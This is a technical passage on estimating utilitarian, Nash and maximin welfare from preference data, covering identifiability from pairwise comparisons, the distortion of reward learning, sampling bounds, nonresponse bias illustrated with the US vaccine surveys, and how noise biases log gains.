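Every response has a mean of 0.50, so the utilitarian rule is indifferent between them. But the product for one person from each half is 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25 under the response that nobody minds and 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.19 under the divisive one. If each person compares one pair out of x, y and the standard response, every pair splits 50:50 in both populations. We therefore can't find the Nash or maximin choice from these answers, however large the sample. Adding a disagreement point worth 0 wouldn't help if people always pick what is better for them, because everyone would prefer each of the three responses to it.

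According to Halpern and colleagues, two papers prove versions of this result for utilities that are weighted sums of an option's features, one by Ge and colleagues and the other by Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis. In both models, one comparison per person can't distinguish a population that is indifferent from one evenly split between strong opposing preferences. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) concludes that the format of the question matters, much as ballot design does in an election.

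Forcing people to choose makes the problem worse by hiding ties. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines whether observed disagreement reflects lasting differences between people, hidden ties, or both. In the example above, a "no preference" button would separate the two populations with one question per person, because everyone in population 1 would press it when comparing y with the standard response.

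### Two comparisons per person

A second comparison can also separate them. Each person compares x with y, and then x with the standard response. If people always pick what they prefer and flip a coin when indifferent, the 50% of population 1 who like caution pick x both times. In population 2, those who pick x over y have no preference between x and the standard response, so only 25% of people pick x both times. With Bradley–Terry choices and η = 5, the gap is smaller, 33% against 25%, but still detectable in a moderate sample. The extra information is in the combination of each person's answers, so the dataset has to record which answers came from the same person.

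Ge and colleagues model utility as a weighted sum of an option's features. They prove that two comparisons per person identify the whole distribution of weights if each person's vector of weights has length 1 and, for any direction in the feature space, the surveyor can find two options that differ in that direction. Their main proofs assume error-free choices, but the results for several comparisons extend to Bradley–Terry choices.

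Under these conditions, one comparison per person is enough for the utilitarian rule. If a person compares many random pairs, the average of the chosen option's features minus the rejected option's points in the same direction as the person's weights. Averaging over people who each answer once gives the direction of the population's mean weights, which determine the mean utility of every option.

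This result differs from the four-person example, where one comparison per person left the utilitarian choice open, because of its conditions, mainly the fixed length of the weights. Fixing the length gives every person the same overall strength of preference, so nobody can care more about everything than others do. Pairwise data don't support this assumption, which settles how to compare utilities between people before anyone has answered a question.

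Ge and colleagues also show that a single graded question, such as whether someone prefers x by at least a given amount, identifies the whole distribution for almost every such amount. They leave open how many people would need to answer it.

Even if two comparisons make the Nash product identifiable, estimating it may take far too many people. Ge and colleagues estimate it by replacing the logarithm with a polynomial, whose average depends on the first k moments of the distribution (the mean, the mean square and so on). For option A in the running example, where gains run from 0.02 to 0.60, their error bound falls below the Nash margin between A and B at about k = 10. Their bound on the sample size for the k-th moment grows with the number of features d as $(d+1)^{3k+2}$. With ten features and k = 10, that factor alone is about 2 × 10³³. This is an upper limit for one method, and a better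 method might need far fewer people.

### The best of three

Another approach is to show each person three options and ask for the best one. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) assumes that people's utilities follow a joint normal distribution, in which someone who likes one option may be more or less likely to like another. The paper proves that with three or more options, infinitely many such distributions fit any set of pairwise win rates. In the simplest case, all options have the same mean utility, and each beats any other half the time, whatever the correlations.

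Best-of-three answers supply what is missing. For options i, j and k,

$$\Pr(i\succ j\succ k)=\Pr(j\succ k)-\Pr(j\text{ is the best of the three}),$$

because anyone who prefers j to k but doesn't put j first must put i first. The answers therefore give the frequency of all six possible rankings, and these frequencies determine the means and correlations, apart from the overall scale and a constant for each person.

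In one simulation with equal means and strong correlations, a model trained on pairwise choices predicted people's remaining choices 50% of the time, no better than chance, while one trained on best-of-three answers reached 79%. The benefit was smaller for real ratings of films, jokes and sushi, where differences in average popularity matter more. Where everyone had ranked the same ten kinds of sushi, accuracy rose from 65% to 68%.

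The unknown constant for each person acts like the offset $a_i$ in reported utilities, so it can change the Nash and maximin choices. Including the disagreement point as one of the options removes this constant. However, the normal distribution has no lower limit, so some fraction of people must have negative gains from every option. The mean log gain is then undefined and the lowest gain is minus infinity. The result is therefore useful for rules that penalise variance, but Nash and maximin would need it to hold for a different distribution.

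### Distortion

A rule that can't always find the best option may still find a good one. The distortion of a rule is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable welfare to the welfare that the rule obtains:

$$\text{distortion}=\sup_{\text{populations}}\ \frac{\max_k U(k)}{U(\text{chosen option})},$$

where U is mean utility. A distortion of 1 means that the rule always finds an optimal option, and a distortion of 4 means that it may obtain only a quarter of the possible welfare.

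Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate it for utilities between 0 and 1, individual Bradley–Terry choices with the same η for everyone, and unlimited comparisons. Under these conditions, standard reward learning picks the option with the highest Borda score, which is the share of comparisons it wins against randomly drawn opponents. For large η, its distortion is at least about η and at most of order η². If each person answers once, no rule can guarantee less than

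$$\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}},$$

which is close to η/2 unless η is small. The upper bound for standard reward learning is the square of this expression.

| η | Chance of picking an option that is better by 0.10 | Best possible distortion | Upper bound for standard reward learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 62% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 73% | 5.00 | 25.0 |
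| 20 | 88% | 10.0 | 100 |

At η = 5, even the best rule may obtain only 39% of the possible welfare in some population. This guarantee gets worse as people choose more accurately, because their mistakes help show how strongly they prefer one option to another. People who pick the worse option 40% of the time evidently care little about the difference, but those who never pick it may care slightly or enormously.

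The proof of the limit resembles the four-person example. A small minority gets 1 from a special option and 0 from the others. Everyone else gets 0 from the special option and a tiny amount from each of the others. Gölz and colleagues balance the sizes of the two groups so that every comparison splits 50:50. The special option has by far the highest mean, but a rule can find it only by guessing. When each person answers two or more questions, the limit still holds for many common rules, but a rule that uses the links between a person's answers might do better.

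A method called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible distortion. It is named after the Nash equilibrium and is unrelated to the Nash product. It chooses a lottery over options such that, on average, people don't prefer any other option or lottery to it.

These bounds describe worst cases. In the running example with η = 5, A beats both B and C in pairwise comparisons, so standard reward learning makes the right utilitarian choice. But real conditions can be less favourable than the bounds assume. If η differs between people, it acts like the personal scale $b_i$ in reported utilities, and people who answer more consistently appear to care more. Developers also usually keep a trained model close to the original one. Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion of standard reward learning can then grow exponentially with η, while Nash learning keeps its guarantee. Their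 example of exponential growth requires the compared responses to differ greatly from those the original model tends to produce. All of these results concern mean utility, so even a distortion of 1 does not guarantee a good outcome under Nash welfare or maximin.

### A compromise that pooled data hide

*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* gives an example in which pooling loses no utilitarian welfare but hides the option that Nash and maximin would choose. Its three alternatives, A, B and C, are unrelated to the A, B and C in the running example. Half the population ranks them A, B, C, and the other half ranks them C, B, A.

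| Alternative | Reward to first camp | Reward to second camp | Mean | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | **0.25** | **0.5** |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

With η = 5, the first camp picks A over B 92.4% of the time and the second camp 7.6% of the time, which averages 50%. The other two pairs also split 50:50. A single reward model gives all three alternatives the same score, so chance variation in the sample decides between them, and half the population gets nothing if A or C is chosen.

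If each comparison is labeled with its camp, the data again show that B is a compromise. In the first camp, the 92.4% choice rate corresponds to a utility difference of ln(0.924/0.076)/5 = 0.5 between A and B, and the difference between B and C is the same. In the second camp the differences are reversed, so B is halfway between best and worst for everyone. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* assumes that the camps are known in advance and uses such labels to estimate each camp's rewards.

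Without labels, best-of-three questions also work here. If people choose in proportion to $e^{\eta u}$, which extends Bradley–Terry to three alternatives, only 7.5% put B first, compared with a third in an indifferent population. B also beats each of the others half the time, which is possible only if as many people rank it first as rank it last. So 7.5% rank it last, and the remaining 85% rank it in the middle.

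### Too few answers or the wrong question

A win rate near 50% can result from a small sample or from a failure of identification, and adding respondents fixes only the first problem. In the running example with η = 1, A wins 50.18% of comparisons against B, so A's lead reaches two standard errors only after about 316,000 comparisons. With η = 5, it takes about 11,400. Sharper choices therefore reduce the sample needed to see which option wins, but they weaken the guarantee that the winner has higher welfare.

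In the four-person example, a million comparisons would give a win rate of 50% with a standard error of 0.05 percentage points, but the data would fit both populations equally well. A confidence interval around the win rate wouldn't reflect this ambiguity, because it covers only sampling error.

Before collecting any data, a surveyor can check for this problem by looking for two plausible populations that would give each answer on the questionnaire with the same frequency but have different best outcomes under the welfare rule. If such a pair exists, the surveyor needs a different questionnaire or a defensible assumption that rules out one of the two populations.

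## Estimating a utilitarian sum

The utilitarian sum is the easiest of the three welfare rules to estimate, because it requires only a mean. If people answer honestly on a bounded scale, a random sample of a few thousand is often enough, whether the population is a city or the whole world. Getting answers from a truly random sample is much harder.

### The standard error of a mean gain

The standard error is σ/√n because the variances of independent draws add. The total of n gains has variance nσ², and dividing the total by n divides its variance by n², which leaves σ²/n.

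To compare A and B in the running example, we use each person's difference, $d_i=g_i(A)-g_i(B)$. This is 0.01 for 99% of people and −0.28 for the other 1%, so the mean is 0.0071 and the standard deviation is 0.29 × √(0.99 × 0.01) = 0.029. With a sample of 1,000 people, the standard error is about 0.0009, so A's mean lead is nearly eight standard errors. B comes out ahead only if the sample includes at least 35 members of the minority instead of the expected 10, which happens less than once in a billion samples.

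This calculation assumes that the same people value both options. If one sample of 1,000 people valued A and a separate sample of 1,000 valued B, the standard error would be 0.0020, because the minority's share would vary by chance independently in each sample.

### Hoeffding's bound

A formal guarantee needs a limit on how often the error exceeds some tolerance ε. Hoeffding's bound provides one without any knowledge of σ, provided that all gains lie between 0 and 1. Write $\bar g$ for the sample mean. For any positive λ, Markov's inequality gives

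$$\Pr(\bar g-U\ge\varepsilon)\le e^{-\lambda n\varepsilon}\,\Big(\mathbb{E}\,e^{\lambda(g-U)}\Big)^n .$$

When g lies between 0 and 1, the expectation on the right is at most $e^{\lambda^2/8}$. The total exponent is then $n\lambda^2/8-\lambda n\varepsilon$, which is smallest at λ = 4ε, where it equals −2nε². The same limit applies to underestimates, so the probability of an error of at least ε in either direction is at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. To keep this below a failure probability δ, the surveyor needs

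$$n\ \ge\ \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For a tolerance of 0.01 and a failure probability of 5%, the required sample size n is 18,445. Halving the tolerance quadruples n. Cutting the failure probability from 5% to one in a million also roughly quadruples it, so n is much less sensitive to the failure probability than to the tolerance. If some options leave people worse off than the disagreement point, gains can range from −1 to 1, and the required sample is four times as large.

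Hoeffding's bound allows for the worst case, in which half the population has a gain of 0 and half a gain of 1. It is therefore very cautious when people's gains are similar. Differences between two options can run from −1 to 1, and the bound requires about 119,000 people for 95% confidence that A beats B. Bardenet and Maillard (2013), in *Concentration inequalities for sampling without replacement*, also give Bernstein's bound, which uses the variance:

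$$\Pr(\bar g-U\ge\varepsilon)\le\exp\Big(-\frac{n\varepsilon^2}{2\sigma^2+\tfrac23 (b-a)\varepsilon}\Big),$$

where a and b are the lowest and highest possible values. Applied to the differences between A and B, it requires only about 660 people.

The surveyor doesn't know σ in advance, and estimating it from a small sample is risky. In 37% of samples of 100 people, nobody belongs to the minority, so everyone reports the same difference and the estimated variance is zero. Bardenet and Maillard derive a version of the bound that uses the sample variance but keeps a term for the full range, so the error bound stays above zero even in these samples.

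### Why the size of the population hardly matters

N doesn't appear in any of these formulas. The chance of drawing a member of the minority is 1% whether the minority has 10,000 members or 80 million. *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) compares this to tasting soup, where one spoonful is enough for a pot of any size if the cook has stirred it well.

Population size has a small effect because surveyors don't ask the same person twice. Each answer leaves fewer people to be uncertain about, which reduces the standard error to

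$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{\frac{N-n}{N-1}}.$$

The second square root is the finite-population correction. With 1,000 respondents, it is 0.9995 for a population of one million and almost exactly 1 for eight billion. Serfling's similar correction to Hoeffding's bound reduces the required sample from 18,445 to about 18,100 for a population of one million and to about 6,500 for a town of 10,000.

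*Sampling and Optimal Preference Elicitation in Simple Mechanisms* (Anagnostides, Fotakis and Patsilinakos, 2022) studies where to put a public facility when everyone wants it nearby. The method is to ask a random sample of people for their preferred locations and choose the median. As the population grows without limit, a sample of order 1/ε² keeps the expected total distance to the facility within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimum.

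The sample size needed to estimate each mean doesn't depend on N, but the total grows with the number of means. A surveyor who wants a separate mean for each of 200 countries, with the same tolerance and failure probability, needs about 18,445 people in nearly every country, or 3.7 million in total.

### Adding noise

Suppose the noise in each report has mean zero and variance ν², and is independent between people and of their gains. As in the formula for repeated answers, it only adds ν²/n to the variance of the mean report. The finite-population correction doesn't apply to this term, so it remains even in a census, but with ten million people it is negligible.

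In a sample of 1,000, noise in the reports may matter more than sampling error. If reports are as noisy as in the Lebanese standard-gamble study, the noise in a person's reported difference between A and B has a standard deviation of about 0.22, compared with 0.029 for the true differences. This raises the standard error of the mean difference from 0.0009 to 0.0070, about the same as A's lead, so B wrongly comes out ahead in about 16% of samples. With 3,900 people, A's lead is twice the standard error, and B comes out ahead in about 2% of samples.

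Errors may not be independent if interviewers influence the answers. If each interviewer questions c people and the errors in their answers have pairwise correlation κ, the noise term grows by a factor of 1 + (c − 1)κ. With 50 interviews per interviewer and a correlation of 0.02, the noise term nearly doubles.

The noise also can't average zero at the ends of a bounded scale. Someone whose true utility is 0 can err only upwards. If their errors would otherwise be normal with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 0.15, and negative answers are recorded as 0, their average report is about 0.06. Hoeffding's bound still applies to these reports, but it shows only that the sample mean is probably close to the population's mean report, which can differ from its mean true utility.

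### Gains without an upper limit

Hoeffding's bound requires an upper limit on gains, which gains measured in money don't have. If we assume only that the variance $\sigma^2$ is finite, Chebyshev's inequality keeps the error of the mean of $n$ samples below $\sigma/\sqrt{n\delta}$ with probability at least $1 - \delta$. According to *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2019), this is essentially the best general guarantee for the plain mean.

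The median of means can give a better estimate. The surveyor divides the answers at random into k equal blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the averages. An extreme answer can distort only its own block's average. By Chebyshev's inequality, each block's average is within twice its standard error of the truth with probability at least 3/4. The median can be off by more than this only if at least half the averages are, which has a probability of at most $e^{-k/8}$. If the surveyor sets k to about 8 ln(1/δ), the error is at most $\sigma\sqrt{32\ln(1/\delta)/n}$ with probability at least 1 − δ.

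The table shows how many people each guarantee requires, in multiples of σ²/ε². The first column of results shows how many would be enough if the sample mean were exactly normal.

| Failure probability | Normal sample mean | Plain mean, Chebyshev | Median of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.8 | 20 | 96 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 100 | 147 |
| One in a million | 24 | 1,000,000 | 442 |

At conventional confidence levels, the plain mean has a better guarantee than the median of means, which is worth using when the failure probability must be well below 1%.

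Neither method can account for large gains or losses among people missing from the sample. Suppose that one person in a million gains 1,000,000 and everyone else gains 0.5. The population mean is 1.5, but 99% of samples of 10,000 people include nobody with the large gain, and both methods then return 0.5. If the sample includes one such person, the plain mean jumps to about 100, while the median of means stays at 0.5. A utilitarian has to count that person's gain in full, although it would be sensible to ignore such an outlier in many other applications. Here σ is 1,000, so the guarantees still hold but require a sample of hundreds of millions of people even for a tolerance of 0.5.

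Lugosi and Mendelson prove that no estimator can do much better if it must work for every distribution with the same variance. Their proof uses two distributions that almost always produce 0 but occasionally produce a large value, which is positive in one distribution and negative in the other. A sample of only zeros could have come from either, so any estimate based on it must be wrong for at least one of them. If the variance is infinite, the error shrinks more slowly as the sample grows. In one such case it falls as $n^{-1/3}$, so halving it takes eight times as many people instead of four. A real population always has a finite variance, but if a few people have enormous stakes, the error can shrink this slowly at any practical sample size.

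### Putting everyone on a 0–1 scale

One way to get bounded gains is to stretch each person's answers so that their worst option scores 0 and their best scores 1:

$$\tilde u_i(k)=\frac{u_i(k)-\min_j u_i(j)}{\max_j u_i(j)-\min_j u_i(j)}.$$

This also corrects for personal scales, which would otherwise weight people unequally in the sum. If reports contain no random noise, the offset $a_i$ and the scale $b_i$ both cancel.

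The drawback is that going from the worst option to the best now counts the same for everyone, however much they have at stake. Suppose the minority in the running example makes up 10% of the population instead of 1%.

| Measure | Mean for A | Mean for B | Mean for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True gains | 0.542 | **0.561** | 0.550 |
| Normalised over A, B and C | **0.900** | 0.773 | 0.100 |
| Normalised over A, B, C and the status quo | 0.904 | **0.940** | 0.925 |

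B has the highest true mean, but normalising over the three options puts A first. The majority's gains differ by only 0.05 between its best and worst options, and the minority's by 0.53. Normalising multiplies the majority's differences by 20 and the minority's by 1.9, so the majority's mild preference outweighs the minority's strong one. Including the status quo makes the two ranges nearly equal, at 0.60 and 0.55, and puts B first again. The ranking of A and B can therefore depend on which other options are included, even if nobody's opinion of A or B changes.

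Normalising also makes noise worse. If each answer has noise with a standard deviation of 0.15, noise alone would put an average gap of about 0.25 between the highest and lowest of three answers, five times the majority's true range. The surveyor would be dividing mostly by noise, and the result would no longer be unbiased.

The standard gamble avoids some of this by using the same two anchors for everyone, regardless of which options are on the list. It still assumes that going from the bad anchor to the good one is worth the same to each person. More data can't test that assumption, because each person's answers only show how they value an option relative to the two anchors.

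### When the people who answer are different

So far the surveyor has received an answer from everyone in the sample. In most real surveys many people don't answer or never receive the questions, and a simple identity shows the effect on the mean. Let $R_i$ be 1 if person i's answer ends up in the data and 0 otherwise, and let f = n/N be the share of the population who answer. The mean gain among respondents is the population average of $R_i g_i$ divided by f. Subtracting U gives

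$$\bar g-U=\frac{\frac1N\sum_i R_i g_i-fU}{f}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(R,g)}{f}.$$

A covariance is a correlation ρ times two standard deviations. The standard deviation of R is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$, so

$$\bar g-U=\rho\times\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}\times\sigma.$$

Meng calls the three factors data quality, data quantity and problem difficulty. The identity holds exactly for any sample, random or not, if the answers are true.

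The identity also shows when population size matters. In a random sample, ρ averages zero and has a typical size of about 1/√N. The second factor is close to √(N/n) when the sample is a small part of the population, so N cancels and the typical error is about σ/√n. If people decide for themselves whether to answer, ρ may not shrink as N grows, so N may not cancel. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) makes the same point about samples drawn without known probabilities.

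One can express the damage as an effective sample size, the size of a random sample with the same mean squared error:

$$n_{\text{eff}}\approx\frac{f}{1-f}\cdot\frac{1}{\rho^2}.$$

Meng estimated from a large survey that ρ was about −0.005 for Trump voters in the 2016 US presidential election. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, give an estimate only about as accurate as 400 random answers would. Ten million answers from a population of eight billion would be about as accurate as 50 random ones.

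In the running example, the relevant correlation is between answering and the difference $d_i$. With 1,000 answers from ten million people, a correlation of −0.0025 cancels A's lead. The correlation reaches this level if members of the minority are about 3.5 times as likely to answer as everyone else, which is quite possible in an open consultation because the choice between A and B matters 28 times as much to them.

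Meng derives a "law of large populations", in which the error relative to that of a random sample grows with √N if ρ and the share f who answer stay the same. If the minority is always 3.5 times as likely to answer, the bias is the same for 1,000 or 100,000 respondents and for ten million or eight billion people, as long as only a small share of the population answers.

### The US vaccine surveys

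Surveyors can rarely measure this bias, because they don't know the true mean. Covid vaccination was an exception, since the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted the doses. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with that count. Carnegie Mellon University's Delphi–Facebook survey had about 250,000 responses a week and overestimated the share of vaccinated adults by 17 percentage points in May 2021. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse, with about 75,000 responses every two weeks, was 14 points too high. The Axios–Ipsos poll had only about 1,000 responses per wave but was 4.2 points too high, and its confidence intervals contained the CDC figure in 10 of 11 waves.

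If the CDC count were off by 5%, the Delphi–Facebook survey's error would still be between 14 and 20 points, so inaccuracy in the CDC count is unlikely to explain the gap between the two. In April 2021, the survey's effective sample size was below 10.

Its confidence intervals were too narrow to see on the paper's graph. Collecting more data with the same bias narrows the interval around the wrong value.

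### Errors in levels and errors in comparisons

The Facebook survey's operators disputed the conclusion in *Big data, big problems* (Reinhart and Tibshirani, 2021). They accept that the survey overestimated vaccination, but say that they designed it to track trends and local outbreaks, and that a constant bias doesn't distort those. They also object that Meng's ρ covers only errors in a population mean and is hard to interpret when people misreport. They calculate that a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to rank states by vaccination as accurately as their survey did on 27 March 2021.

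*Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) found further support for this in the same survey. The survey's median effective sample size was 15 for the level of vaccination in the US, but 10,113 for the week-to-week change. In a separate calculation, the effective size was 7 for the level and 1,999 for the difference between women and men.

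The utilitarian rule needs only the differences between options, so if the people who answer are more positive about everything, their extra enthusiasm cancels out. The bias remains if people who prefer A are more or less likely to answer than people who prefer B, as in the open consultation. Bradley and colleagues also found that the Facebook survey's error grew from a few points in January to 17 in May, so a bias isn't always steady enough to cancel.

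### Probability samples, weighting and follow-up

The standard remedy is to start from a probability sample, in which everyone has a known, positive chance of selection. Axios–Ipsos uses a panel that Ipsos recruits by mail from a list of US addresses, providing internet access and tablets to members who have none. Delphi–Facebook also drew people at random, but only from active Facebook users, and most people it invited didn't take part.

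Weighting counts people from under-represented groups more heavily. In the running example, it would remove the bias if the surveyor knew who belonged to the minority and how large it was. Weighting by age and sex would not reduce the bias if the minority had the same ages and sexes as everyone else. Delphi–Facebook didn't weight by education, and people without a degree remained under-represented by nearly 20 percentage points. Household Pulse did weight by education and race, but its estimate was still more than ten points too high in late May.

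*The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026) examined a US election survey of 60,000 people matched to the adult population on characteristics such as sex and race. Among confirmed voters, the correlation ρ for Trump was still −0.0030 in 2024. Correcting the state estimates with the correlations from 2016 cut the typical error from 13 points to 5. A welfare survey can't be corrected this way because there is no record of people's true utilities. It could include questions with known answers, such as whether people voted, but these help only to the extent that the answers are related to utilities.

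Surveyors can reduce nonresponse bias by following up with a random sample of the people who didn't answer. Suppose a surveyor invites 2,000 people at random and 1,000 answer. The surveyor picks 200 of the others at random, pursues them with visits or payments, and uses their mean as the estimate for all 1,000 who didn't answer. If all 200 reply, the nonresponse bias disappears, and the overall estimate is about as precise as one from 670 random respondents. If half of the 200 still refuse, a quarter of the original sample remains unrepresented.

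Without assumptions about non-respondents, the uncertainty is very large. Chooi cites a calculation by Dominitz and Manski in which a poll's reported error of about 3% grows to about 49% if non-respondents could hold any view.

### Reaching a worldwide population

These remedies depend on good lists of people and good statistics about them, which vary widely between countries. According to Yang and colleagues, 87% of US adults and 40% of Indian adults were active Facebook users in 2021, and 76% of the Indian users were men. Even after weighting, 74% of Indian respondents to the Facebook survey had been to college, compared with 13% in the census. The survey overestimated first-dose vaccination in India by 37 points on average, and its median effective sample size was 2.

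A telephone survey of about 2,700 Indians a week did better but was still 14 points too high, with a median effective size of 9. It was a probability survey, and its weighted sample closely matched the census on age, sex, education and the urban–rural split. Its response rate was 55%, slightly higher than Axios–Ipsos's 50%, but Axios–Ipsos had a median effective size of 859 over a comparable period. Readers could not have told from the response rate or the demographic match that the Indian survey's estimates were so much worse.

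The worldwide mean is the average of the national means, weighted by population, so its error is the same weighted average of the national errors. Cousins (2022), in *Uncertainty and the Social Planner's Problem*, notes that the utilitarian rule is sensitive to the average error across groups, while egalitarian rules depend more on the errors for disadvantaged groups. Random errors in different countries partly cancel, but biases in the same direction do not. India has about 18% of the world's population. If its survey estimate of the mean difference between A and B were off by 0.14 on the 0–1 scale, and every other country's estimate were exact, the worldwide estimate would be off by 0.025, more than three times A's lead.

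## Estimating a Nash product

The Nash product also reduces to a mean, in this case of the logarithms of people's gains. A logarithm falls without limit as a gain approaches zero, so the people who gain least have much more influence on this estimate than on a utilitarian one, and small errors in their reports can determine the ranking.

### Why the surveyor takes logarithms first

It might seem simpler to multiply the sampled gains together. Suppose a surveyor draws n people independently, multiplies their gains, and repeats the whole survey many times. The average of the products approaches

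$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\prod_{i\in S} g_i\Big]=U^n,$$

because the expected value of a product of independent numbers is the product of their expected values. Since U is the mean gain, this average ranks options exactly as the utilitarian sum does. In the running example it puts A first, although B has the higher Nash product. The average of the sampled logarithms has the expected value L, which is the quantity the Nash rule needs.

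Logarithms also keep the errors manageable. If the estimate of L is off by Δ, the estimated geometric mean is off by a factor of $e^{\Delta}$ and the product over the population by a factor of $e^{N\Delta}$. With ten million people and Δ = 0.001, the geometric mean is off by 0.1%, while the product is off by a factor with more than 4,300 digits. The true geometric means of A and B are 0.580 and 0.586, a difference of about 1%, but their true products differ by a factor with more than 45,000 digits.

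*No-Regret Learning for Fair Multi-Agent Social Welfare Optimization* (Zhang, Deo-Campo Vuong and Luo, 2024) shows how much the choice between the raw product and the geometric mean matters. A learner repeatedly picks one of several actions and sees the utilities that the action gives to N people. Its regret is the total welfare it loses, over T rounds, by not knowing the best strategy from the start. If welfare is the raw product, earlier algorithms keep regret to about $\sqrt{T}$. For the geometric mean, Zhang and colleagues prove that in the worst case regret must grow roughly as $T^{(N-1)/N}$. With ten people, halving the average regret per round takes about 1,000 times as many rounds for the geometric mean, compared with four times as many for the raw product.

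The product seems easier to learn mainly because it is small. If ten people each have a utility of 0.5, the product is less than 0.001, so even an estimate of zero is within 0.001 of the true value.

The surveyor must also decide whether to set the tolerance on the mean log gain or on the geometric mean. Geometric means of 0.001 and 0.000001 are less than 0.001 apart, but their logarithms differ by 6.9. Cousins prefers the geometric mean for error guarantees because it has the same units as the utilities. The two scales are about equally convenient for comparing options that are both far from zero.

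### Sampling error when every report is exact

The variance of log gains is usually finite, even when gains can be arbitrarily close to zero. If gains are spread evenly between 0 and 1, −ln g has an exponential distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. A sample of 1,000 people then estimates the mean log gain with a standard error of 0.032. The tenth of the population with the lowest gains contributes 63% of the variance. The variance is infinite only if tiny gains are implausibly common. In one borderline case, about one person in 53,000 has a gain below $10^{-100}$.

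A more realistic difficulty is a small group with low gains. In the running example, moving from A to B lowers each majority member's log gain by 0.017 and raises each minority member's by 2.71. The mean difference favours B by 0.0104, but the standard deviation across people is 0.271, and the 1% minority accounts for 99% of the variance.

| Comparison of A and B | Utilitarian sum | Nash product |
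|---|---|---|
| Better option | A | B |
| Mean lead | 0.0071 | 0.0104 |
| Standard deviation of individual differences | 0.029 | 0.271 |
| Standard error with 1,000 people | 0.0009 | 0.0086 |
| Sample at which the lead is two standard errors | About 70 | About 2,700 |

A sample of 1,000 people is expected to include ten members of the minority. If it includes six or fewer, it wrongly favours A, which happens in about one sample in eight. A sample of 4,000 is expected to include 40 and wrongly favours A if it includes 24 or fewer, which happens less than once in 200 samples.

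When a sample gives the wrong ranking, the standard error calculated from it also tends to be too small. If only three of the 1,000 respondents belong to the minority, the calculated standard error is 0.0047, about half the true value, and A seems to lead by 1.8 standard errors. If the surveyor knows who belongs to the minority, a stratified sample that fixes the minority's share at 1% avoids the problem. Everyone within each group has the same gains, so no sampling error would remain.

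Nonresponse can reverse the ranking at any sample size. B stays ahead only while the minority makes up more than about 0.62% of respondents. If its members are 40% less likely to answer than everyone else, their share falls below that level and A comes first. Under the utilitarian rule, the risk was instead that the minority would answer too often.

A formal guarantee needs a lower limit on gains, because Hoeffding's bound applies only to quantities with a known range. If every gain lies between 0.02 and 1, log gains have a range of 3.91, and the bound requires 3.91² times as many people as for estimating the mean gain. For a tolerance of 0.01 and a failure probability of 5%, the required sample is about 282,000 people. If gains can be as low as 0.001, it rises to about 880,000.

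The polynomial method of Ge and colleagues also needs a known positive lower limit on gains, and it needs more moments when that limit is low. With gains between 0.02 and 0.60, ten moments brought their error bound below B's lead, but it takes nearly 50 if the lower limit is 0.001.

### How noise biases a logarithm

Now suppose that a person with true gain x reports x + e, where the noise e has mean zero and standard deviation ν. When the noise is small compared with x,

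$$\ln(x+e)\approx \ln x+\frac{e}{x}-\frac{e^2}{2x^2}.$$

On average the second term vanishes, but the third does not, because e² is never negative. The reported log gain therefore has a bias of approximately

$$-\frac{\nu^2}{2x^2}.$$

For someone whose true gain is 0.2, an error of −0.1 lowers the logarithm by 0.69, while an error of +0.1 raises it by only 0.41. The table shows the bias for normally distributed noise with ν = 0.1, and how often a report is zero or negative and so has no logarithm.

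| True gain | Approximate bias in the log gain | Reports at or below zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.02 | Fewer than one in a million |
| 0.3 | −0.056 | 0.1% |
| 0.2 | −0.125 | 2.3% |
| 0.1 | Approximation fails | 16% |
| 0.02 | Approximation fails | 42% |

More respondents don't reduce this bias. If everyone's true gain were 0.5, noise would give the mean log gain a standard error of about 0.02 with 100 respondents, the same size as the bias. With 10,000 respondents, the standard error would fall to about 0.002, but the bias would still be about 0.02.

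The bias also differs between options, so it can change the ranking. Suppose option D gives half the population 0.80 and the other half 0.20, while option E gives everyone 0.395. D has a geometric mean of 0.40 and should win. With ν = 0.1, noise lowers the mean log gain by about 0.066 under D and 0.032 under E. This difference is more than twice D's true lead of 0.013 in mean log gain, so E comes first in the estimate. Because the bias adds a penalty on low gains, the surveyor is in effect applying a more egalitarian rule than the Nash rule.

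At gains close to zero, the direction of the error depends on how the analyst handles reports of zero or less, which have no logarithm. Leaving them out removes the reports with the most negative errors. In the running example with ν = 0.1, it would remove 42% of the minority's reports on A. The remaining reports have a mean log of about −2.8 instead of the true −3.9, which corresponds to a gain of 0.06 instead of 0.02. A then leads B by about 0.01 in estimated mean log gain, however large the sample.

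Noise in a real survey could easily be larger than this. If reports were as noisy as in the Lebanese standard-gamble study, ν would be about 0.22, and about 46% of the minority's reports on A and about 0.3% of the majority's would be zero or negative. Replacing such reports with a small positive number keeps those people in the estimate, but the choice of number affects the result.

### A true gain of zero

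Even without noise, some people may gain nothing from an option, and one such person makes L minus infinity. A sample of 1,000 misses that person 99.99% of the time and returns a finite estimate, so the error is infinite in nearly every sample. If every option has someone who gains nothing, all the options tie at minus infinity, and even a perfect census doesn't help the surveyor choose.

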